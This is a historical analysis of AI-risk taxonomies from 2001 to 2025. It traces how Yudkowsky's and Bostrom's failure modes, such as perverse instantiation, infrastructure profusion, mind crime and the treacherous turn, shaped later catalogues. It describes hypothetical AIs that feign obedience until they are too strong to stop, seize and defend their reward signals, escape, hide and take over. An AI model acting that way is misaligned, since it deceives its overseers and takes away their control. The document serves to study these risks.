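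The treacherous turn also doesn't require the AI to have planned it long in advance. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy may at first give helpful answers and earn money because it has no better method. Once it is able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it may do that instead.

The three modes are ways a project can fail, so they omit a danger that was prominent in 2002, that a small group might build a superintelligence to rule the world and succeed. Such a group would not have failed by its own standards. Bostrom also describes the control problem from the viewpoint of a sponsor, who could be one person or all of humanity and who wants a machine that pursues the sponsor's goals. His example of betrayal is a technician who breaks into the code at night and changes "serve humanity" to "serve Dr. T. R. Eason". If the sponsor has bad intentions, solving the control problem makes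 matters worse.

### Perverse instantiation

In perverse instantiation, a superintelligence satisfies the terms of its final goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. ("Final goal" is Bostrom's 2014 term for a supergoal.) He gives a series of examples:

| Final goal | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses our faces into permanent smiles |
| Make us smile without interfering directly with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls them |
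| Make us happy | Puts electrodes in our pleasure centres |
| Avoid a bad conscience | Removes the part of itself that produces guilt |
| Maximise future reward | Takes over its reward signal and fixes it at the maximum |

The AI chooses these methods because they achieve the stated goal more fully than the ordinary ones. If the goal were to maximise our pleasure, even the electrodes would be inefficient, since the AI could upload everyone, record one minute of ecstasy, and replay it forever on fast computers. It might know that nobody meant this, but it would use that knowledge only to seem obedient until it was too strong to stop.

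In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher stresses that the programmers' mistake can be as small as overlooking one implication of the goal they wrote.

The 2001 design document already covered some of this, including wireheading and an AI that proposes to rewire a programmer's brain. Yudkowsky warned more generally in his glossary that a system built to find whatever goals satisfy people most could take a short cut by altering their brains, as in Bostrom's example of the electrodes.

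Bostrom adopted only part of the 2001 list. Non-malicious mistakes and autonomic blindness, in which many small decisions add up to a disaster, are not among his three malignant failure modes. Yudkowsky expected an AI to make fewer of these errors as it grew more intelligent, whereas perverse instantiation becomes more dangerous with intelligence.

How much do the examples prove? They show that several short, appealing goals fail, but not that every goal does. Bostrom says that even if we search hard and find no perverse instantiation of a goal, we should worry that a superintelligence will find one. That is sensible caution when there is no second attempt, but it makes the worry almost impossible to dispel. In a note on confining AIs, he suggests a rule that gives it some limits. Someone who has been certain N times that a system was safe, and wrong each time, should put the chance that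 the next version is safe no higher than:

1 / (N + 1)

After three failed versions of "make us smile", the programmers should be at most 25 percent confident in the fourth. This rule sets only an upper limit on their confidence and does not give the probability that the fourth version will fail.

### Infrastructure profusion

In infrastructure profusion, the AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for achieving its goal, which leaves nothing for anyone else. The goal itself may be harmless, such as finding a proof, but people would be harmed if the AI turned the solar system into a computer to find it. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. When he told the paperclip story in 2003, he didn't explain why anyone would build such a machine, but managing a factory is a plausible reason.

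The obvious remedy is to ask for fewer paperclips. Bostrom argues that this may not work. Suppose that the goal is to make at least one million, and that the AI has apparently done so. A sensible AI can never be completely certain of this, since it might have miscounted or have false memories. Let the chance that it has failed be ε, and suppose that another round of production and checking would halve it. If success is worth 1 to the AI, the expected gain from continuing is:

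ε / 2

With ε at one in a billion, the gain is tiny but still above zero, and the AI has no better option. If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, the AI stops making them but keeps counting and inspecting them, and may build ever larger computers to look for ways it could be mistaken. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails for the same reason.

The AI could instead stop searching as soon as it found a plan with a 95 percent chance of success. This rule offers no guarantee, because the first such plan it found might be to do everything possible to maximise the chance of success. But an AI that checked small plans first would probably build one factory and stop.

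The argument assumes that the AI's goal does not penalise further action. If the goal included a penalty c for each extra round, the AI would stop once ε / 2 fell below c. Bostrom acknowledges that a goal might penalise plans with excessively wide effects. He claims that people can convince themselves they have found a solution much more easily than they can find one.

This improves on the 2001 document. Yudkowsky had written that an AI would have no reason to go on existing once it had fulfilled a goal that no later event could undo. In a footnote, he wondered whether it would then do nothing, keep pursuing an old subgoal or act at random. Bostrom's AI never reaches that point, because it never becomes certain that it has fulfilled its goal.

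He applies the same reasoning to wireheading, in which an AI seizes its own reward signal. Such an AI could still be dangerous, because it would use spare resources to protect the signal, build backups and search for new threats to it. Bostrom compares it to an addict, who may lose interest in the world but still has to secure the next dose. He concedes in a note that some designs might leave the AI safely inert.

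### Mind crime

The third mode concerns simulated people inside the machine. An AI might create trillions of detailed simulations of people to learn about human psychology, expose them to different stimuli, and delete them when it had learned enough. If the simulations were conscious, this might be equivalent to a genocide with more victims than any in history. A superintelligence could also threaten to mistreat simulated people to blackmail someone outside, or create them to make outsiders wonder whether they themselves were simulated.

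Nobody knows how accurately a machine could predict people without simulating them in enough detail to make the simulations conscious. Bostrom argues that even a small chance of suffering matters when there are so many simulations. For example, a trillion simulations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, amount to a billion expected victims.

Mind crime fits the definition of a malignant failure less well than the other two modes. An AI could run its experiments, delete the victims and then give humanity a splendid future. It could also commit the crime during development, while its makers could still shut it down and try again. Either would be an enormous moral catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one.

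The idea had several forerunners. Hanson described the torture of stolen uploads in 1994, and Bostrom wrote in 2004 about conscious workers who never have any fun. An odder forerunner is the third bang in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which considers that we might be living in a computer simulation that someone could shut down, possibly because of something we did. In 2014 he described much the same event, except that the simulated people are in our machines and are deleted once they are no longer useful. An endnote on mind crime supports the connection by citing his paper on the simulation argument.

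### Four kinds of evidence for descent

Similar ideas can arise independently, so a resemblance between a text of 2001 and one of 2014 does not show that the second came from the first. A citation shows that an author knew an earlier work, but authors often leave out sources or credit a more respectable one. Distinctive shared wording is good evidence of influence unless both authors took it from someone else. A shared example is the strongest evidence when its incidental details also match. Dividing the subject into the same categories is weak evidence if the division is obvious.

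The Riemann example is a good test because it exists in three versions:

| Version | The task | What the AI builds from the solar system | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky 2001 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | "Computronium", matter arranged for computing | The AI looks too few steps ahead, or its makers turn a subgoal into a supergoal |
| Bostrom 2002 | Solve a mathematical problem | A giant calculating device | The makers turn a subgoal into a supergoal |
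| Bostrom 2014 | Evaluate the Riemann hypothesis | "Computronium" | Nothing limits how many resources the AI uses |

In 2002 Bostrom dropped the name of the problem but referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft for further analysis. He also used Yudkowsky's terms "subgoal" and "supergoal". The citation, the vocabulary and the shared example show about as clearly as they could that Bostrom's account derives from Yudkowsky's.

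The endnote to the 2014 version credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, by way of a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and does not mention Yudkowsky. The 2001 document still seems to have influenced it, since Bostrom's heading, "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", was Yudkowsky's name for the scenario, and the word "computronium" reappears. One detail comes from Bostrom's own 2002 version, in which the machine killed the person who asked the question. In 2014 it uses the atoms of "whomever once cared about the answer".

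It is still fair to credit Minsky. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing the story from him, in slightly different words, although the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it possibly began with Minsky. The idea therefore seems to be Minsky's, but its form in *Superintelligence* owes more to Yudkowsky.

The explanation of the failure changed more than the story. Yudkowsky's remedy was to give an AI the reasons behind a request, not just the request. That would not be enough for someone who valued a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake, because an AI that shared this goal might still use the whole solar system to pursue it. *Superintelligence* treats the goal's lack of a limit as the problem, and Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 12*, accordingly lists the example under infrastructure profusion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician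 at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This does not test the argument, which concerns a superintelligence with an unbounded goal.

Other parts of the book also give credit in one direction while the wording points in another:

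| Idea in 2014 | Whom Bostrom credits | Link to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that serve almost any final goal | Omohundro | He called them "convergent subgoals" in 2001, and Bostrom also calls them convergent |
| Wireheading | The novelist Larry Niven, for the word | He used the word in 2001 for an AI that values a sign of success |
| Safeguards that work until circumstances change | Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Direct citation |
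| A "flight recorder" that logs everything an AI does | Nobody | The 2001 document has a section with this name |

Shared wording can be misleading evidence of borrowing. The word "wireheading" is older than either text, so both men could have taken it from science fiction. "Flight recorder" comes from aviation, but applying it to a permanent record of an AI's activity is unusual enough to suggest borrowing.

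Unlike the examples, the structure of the 2014 scheme has no precedent in the earlier ones. Yudkowsky sorted failures in 2001 by what goes wrong in the goal system, and Bostrom sorted disasters in 2002 by what is left of the future. The three modes of 2014 differ in where the harm arises, which can be in the result itself, in the equipment used to get it, or in the computations inside the AI. The modes can overlap. Bostrom says the paperclip case could count as infrastructure profusion because of the factories or as perverse instantiation because of the excess paperclips. He also calls the list incomplete.

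### The outsourcers return in chapter 11

The outsourcing scenario certainly comes from Bostrom's earlier work, because he reused his own text. In the Chapter 11 section "Unconscious outsourcers?", the uploads now hire firms with names such as Gauss-Modules. Bostrom kept the hand-knitted cardigans, the eighth decimal place, the Kwakiutl chiefs, and the nightingale and the toad. He also kept the "uninhabited society", which he now also calls a "Disneyland without children".

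Bostrom made two substantial additions in 2014. In 2004 he had described how uploads could lead to an unconscious society, but he now thinks the danger is greatest with AI, which might be built very differently from a human mind. He also asks whether hard-working uploads would suffer. He argues that we should not answer by imagining ourselves in their place, because their owners could adjust their moods directly and would choose the most productive one. That might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines running on a steep treadmill for 49 years until the next break, which is also death. He claims only that we do not know which mood the owners would choose.

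Although the outcome could remove nearly everything of value, it is not one of the three malignant failure modes. Those begin when one project's AI gains a decisive advantage, whereas chapter 11 is about a world in which several powers coexist and each company may get exactly the workers it wanted. The three modes therefore cover less than the 2002 taxonomy, which covered competition as well as projects that go wrong.

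### What later writers kept

The three modes remained in use as reference terms. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, a glossary entry last edited in January 2022, still lists perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime as the three basic types.

Three papers from 2025 suggest that the concept of existential catastrophe has lasted better than any of Bostrom's ways of dividing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Bales's paper on polycrisis both use the concept, but the first organises its argument around economies, states and cultures, and the second around harms that make one another worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies risks by features such as intent and the number of agents involved. Intent was also one of the main divisions of the 2008 volume, but it is such an obvious way to sort disasters that the overlap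 is not good evidence of influence. None of the three papers is organised by the classes of 2002 or 2013 or by the malignant failure modes, though three is a small sample.

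## What other catalogues of 2014 to 2018 took from the early schemes

Four catalogues of AI risk by authors other than Bostrom came out between the end of 2014 and 2018. They are a better test of the early schemes' influence than Bostrom's later work, since he could be expected to reuse his own ideas. The catalogues' texts and reference lists suggest that they took many examples and a few definitions from the works of 2001 to 2008, but very little of the way those works classified risks.

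### A survey that sorts remedies

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or outdo humans at a wide variety of tasks. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Their survey, which went online in December 2014, sorts the proposals into actions by society (such as regulating research), outside constraints on the machine (such as confining it), and designs that make the machine safe from within. Yudkowsky had also sorted strategies in 2008, but by how many people would have to cooperate.

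The opening pages, which explain why AGI might be dangerous, draw on the early works for both of their definitions. The survey defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill at least ten million people, a figure from the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The survey treats this figure as a threshold, but the volume's editors had given it only as an example of a disaster that was clearly large enough, and had left the boundary open.

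In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy define an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. They cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for this definition, but his is wider and would also include an AI that kept everyone alive in permanent confinement.

They also cite the 2002 paper for the danger that AGI could give overwhelming power to whoever controls it. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, they then set that danger aside to concentrate on machines that do harm even though their owners mean well. They quote his line about the AI that can use your atoms for something else, and their reference list includes his 2001 design document, Posner's book and Hanson's 1994 paper on uploads. They did not get any of this from *Superintelligence*, which came out after they wrote the survey, too late for them to take proper account of it.

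Some early ideas did reach the survey indirectly. It warns that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might rewire their brains to make them easier to please. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning in 2001, but the survey credits a 2012 paper.

### Timing and cause in Yampolskiy's matrix

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, uses a grid of eight cells to classify how an AI becomes dangerous. The danger can arise before or after deployment, and it can come from someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system's own changes to itself.

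| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A criminal writes hostile software, or an insider sabotages a good project | Engineers upload an unvetted person, whose faults grow with their power | Astronomers run a program they received in an alien signal | A self-improving AI drops its built-in rules as it develops |
| After deployment | A hacker flips one sign, and an AI that was curing cancer starts to cause it | A user gives a badly thought-out order | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the AI friendly | An AI behaves well for years, then takes over |

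Yampolskiy's main concern is people who build an AI to do harm, whom the works of 2001 to 2008 had almost ignored. He argues that a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault, which makes malicious AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. He points out that critics who expect engineers to remove accidental faults have no answer to deliberate ones. He repeated the ranking a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). The argument is good on severity but is weak evidence of likelihood, since a malicious builder still has to get a powerful AI working before a careless one does.

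Yampolskiy writes that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first systematic classification of the pathways to malevolent AI. He names as precursors a 2014 paper by Eray Özkural and two of Turchin's maps from 2015. His 46 references include Joy's essay, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more, and a 2006 paper by Bostrom on singletons. He does not cite the 2001 design document, the 2002 paper or the 2008 volume. He knew of them, because the survey he had just written with Sotala cites all three.

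Yampolskiy's taxonomy still contains older ideas. The upload whose human flaws become dangerous resembles the first of Bostrom's shrieks, but Yampolskiy gives no source for it. He cites one of Turchin's maps for the AI that builds excessive infrastructure to achieve a trivial goal and for the AI that kills people to protect itself. Bostrom and Omohundro had made those arguments earlier and at greater length.

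The columns are harder to trace. "On purpose", "by mistake" and "environment" correspond roughly to the hostile acts, unintended consequences and natural risks of the 2008 volume. But this is weak evidence of borrowing, because the categories are obvious choices and "environment" here means the surroundings of a computer system.

The matrix departs more clearly from Bostrom's 2002 paper. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that it covers every path to a dangerous system, regardless of likelihood or potential damage. The last cell therefore contains both an AI that takes over the world and IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad data. Bostrom's classes would separate these two cases but would not help an engineer work out when to look for the fault.

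Some cases also don't fit the categories they are placed in. Yampolskiy lists under mistakes an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce sharia law, even though it works exactly as its makers intended. An AI built to enforce liberal democracy could also work as its makers intended, but he adds that it would look just as malevolent to the Islamic State.

Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, uses the matrix as the starting point for its own classification of causes, on the grounds that it was highly cited, simple, comprehensive and well defined. Its example of deliberate misuse after deployment is someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain, a harm too small for any of Bostrom's four classes.

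### Sotala's scenarios without a superintelligence

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter, Sotala argues that the risks from AGI are disjunctive, meaning that things could go wrong in several ways and any one of them would be enough. Most discussion of AGI had assumed a single scenario, in which a research group builds a machine that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics had complained that this scenario depends on many specific details, and Sotala agrees.

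Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of the chapter, defines a catastrophe scenario by its answers to five questions: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it must be before it turns against people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. The second question has a continuous range of answers. The main options for the other four give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations.

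The number of options does not measure the danger, because all 48 require somebody to build a very capable AI and because they can occur together. In an earlier series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and points out that they are not mutually exclusive. Bostrom's method of adding separate probabilities would therefore not work on them.

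The main departure from the early schemes is that the AI needs only the "crucial capabilities" for doing enormous damage, such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, and need not be a superintelligence. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. The AI need not escape either. Its owners might release it because they want to keep up with competitors, trust it, think it deserves freedom, or are dying and have nothing to lose. Or it might officially only give advice, but no employee dares to ignore it because it has always been right.

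If there are several AIs, each may also have reason to attack early. Suppose one would have a 60 percent chance of success if it could prepare for another year, but there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will move first. Waiting gives it a 6 percent chance, so attacking now is better even with only a 10 percent chance. Most such attacks would fail, but a failed attack might kill hundreds of millions of people.

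Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage" to the decisive one described in Bostrom's 2014 book. A machine has a major advantage if it can cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, the same threshold the survey uses. Because of this threshold, the catalogue includes weaker machines, most of which would not count as existential risks under the survey's definition.

In one of the example scenarios, companies and governments hand functions over to AIs one at a time, until everyone depends on the AIs and they make all the decisions. This idea is older than any of the taxonomies, since Kaczynski had described almost the same process in the passage that Joy quoted in 2000.

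### From computer viruses to a galactic AI

Turchin and Denkenberger include even weaker machines. Their 2018 classification sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause them. They chose the first criterion because it indicates roughly how much time there is to prepare, and the second because it indicates whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

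| Level of AI | Example of a catastrophe | Early work cited for a related idea |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, good at one kind of task | A computer virus with some AI disables power, transport and food production | Hanson's 2008 chapter on social collapse |
| Young AI, slightly above human level | An AI in hiding starts a nuclear war to stop its rivals | Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, on why an escaped AI would hide |
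| Mature AI, in control of the Earth or more | An AI covers the universe with smiling faces | Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter |

The first row links AI to Hanson's account of social collapse, a connection absent from the 2008 volume. Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who use it.

They consider a young AI dangerous because it has little time before rivals appear. They guess that about a hundred teams are trying to build AGI and will all succeed within the same two years, about a week apart on average. They doubt that a week is long enough to gain a decisive lead, since a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. Yudkowsky had thought six hours might be enough. If they are right, several AIs could be fighting for survival at once, and causing a crude catastrophe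 might be the quickest way for one of them to stop the others.

This catalogue draws on the early works more than the other three do. Turchin and Denkenberger take the term "seed AI" from the 2001 design document and the danger of a global dictatorship from Bostrom's 2002 paper. They cite Yudkowsky's 2003 table and also use his 2001 label "failure of friendliness" without saying where it comes from. They do not cite Turchin's 2008 Russian book.

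Other shared examples are less reliable evidence of borrowing. Turchin and Denkenberger, like Yudkowsky, mention Eurisko, the program whose rules learned to cheat. In Yudkowsky's account its programmer, Lenat, protected part of the code, whereas in theirs a self-replicating rule killed the program. They cite Lenat's own article and seem not to have got the story from Yudkowsky. For the paperclip machine, they cite a 2017 online comment by Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom's 2003 paper.

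They borrow "shriek" for an AI that leaves for space and prevents people from ever following it or building another AI. People would go on living much as they do now, which sounds more like a crunch. "Shriek" is correct only if the departing AI counts as a form of posthumanity, a condition Bostrom had put in a footnote.

That case also does not fit Turchin and Denkenberger's own definition. They limit the article to human extinction and the end of civilization, and exclude Bostrom's wider category of existential risk. Yet they describe people whom a benevolent AI keeps like pets, or makes happier, calmer and less human. Nobody has to die in those scenarios. The scenarios belong on the list only if losing humanity's potential is a catastrophe in itself, which is the part of Bostrom's definition the article left out.

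### Did the early schemes supply the content or the stakes?

This evidence could mean that later authors took their content from the early schemes and rearranged it. It could also mean that they mainly took a definition of what is at stake, and drew their structure from safety engineering and risk analysis.

| Catalogue | Definition of the stakes | Examples and failures | Principle of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
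| Sotala and Yampolskiy | From the 2008 volume, and a narrower version of Bostrom's | Several, with citations | Their own: type of remedy |
| Yampolskiy | None | Several, mostly second-hand or without credit | Timing and cause |
| Sotala | Ten million deaths, as in the survey | The takeover story, as a foil | The separate assumptions of that story |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Their own: extinction or the end of civilization | Many, with citations | The AI's power and the responsible agent |

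The best case for the second reading is the model in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). It uses a fault tree, which traces an accident back through the events that could cause it, to connect six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says this method came from the nuclear industry. But even here the conditions come from the literature on AI risk, including Yudkowsky's 2001 document and Omohundro's 2008 paper, and Barrett and Baum decline to define a major global catastrophe.

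The second reading is therefore weakest on the stakes, although that is where it should have the most support. These definitions all differ, and none adopts Bostrom's in full. The ten-million figure spread more widely than his idea of lost potential, perhaps because deaths are easier to count.

The structure of these catalogues came partly from engineering. Yampolskiy calls AI safety a subfield of cybersecurity and uses "deployment", a term from software development. Turchin and Denkenberger cite research on human error and compare AI disasters to Chernobyl, where several faults at different levels combined. However, two of the catalogues use an older story about a single AI as a framework. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale of AI power follows a timeline from what they call the "canonical works" of Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014, and Sotala derived his questions by breaking down Bostrom's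 argument.

The first reading fits the evidence better, except for malicious builders, hackers and narrow AI, most of which the later authors had to add. The catalogues are not independent evidence, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote three of the four between them. Yampolskiy thanks Turchin, Baum and Barrett for comments on a draft, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and Baum for ideas.

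### What a later history remembers

The 2023 history of AI safety by Burden and colleagues is a useful check because they wrote none of the catalogues. They credit Yudkowsky with the idea of Friendly AI, and Bostrom with the paperclip machine and a definition of superintelligence. Their notes do not include Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume or any of the four catalogues. This fits the view that concepts and examples outlasted the schemes they came from, but the evidence is modest because a short history of AI safety has no particular need to discuss taxonomies.

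Burden and colleagues' history also dates catastrophic misuse of AI by people too late, listing it among the concerns that researchers added after *Superintelligence*. In 2002 Bostrom had already described a small group ruling the world through the first superintelligence, and Hibbard made a related complaint in 2003. Readers could easily miss this if they knew the early period only through its most famous examples, in which the builders always mean well.

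The survey, the fault-tree model and Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification all cite Yudkowsky's 2001 document, although, according to Burden and colleagues, he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

The history distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. In "outer" misalignment, people train an AI towards the wrong objective, and in "inner" misalignment, the AI learns a different objective from the one they trained it on. This resembles the distinction between philosophical and technical failure in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but the two probably arose separately, since Burden and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on systems that learn by training for the inner kind. The border is also in a different place. A machine rewarded for producing smiles is a case of outer misalignment, whereas Yudkowsky called it a technical failure.
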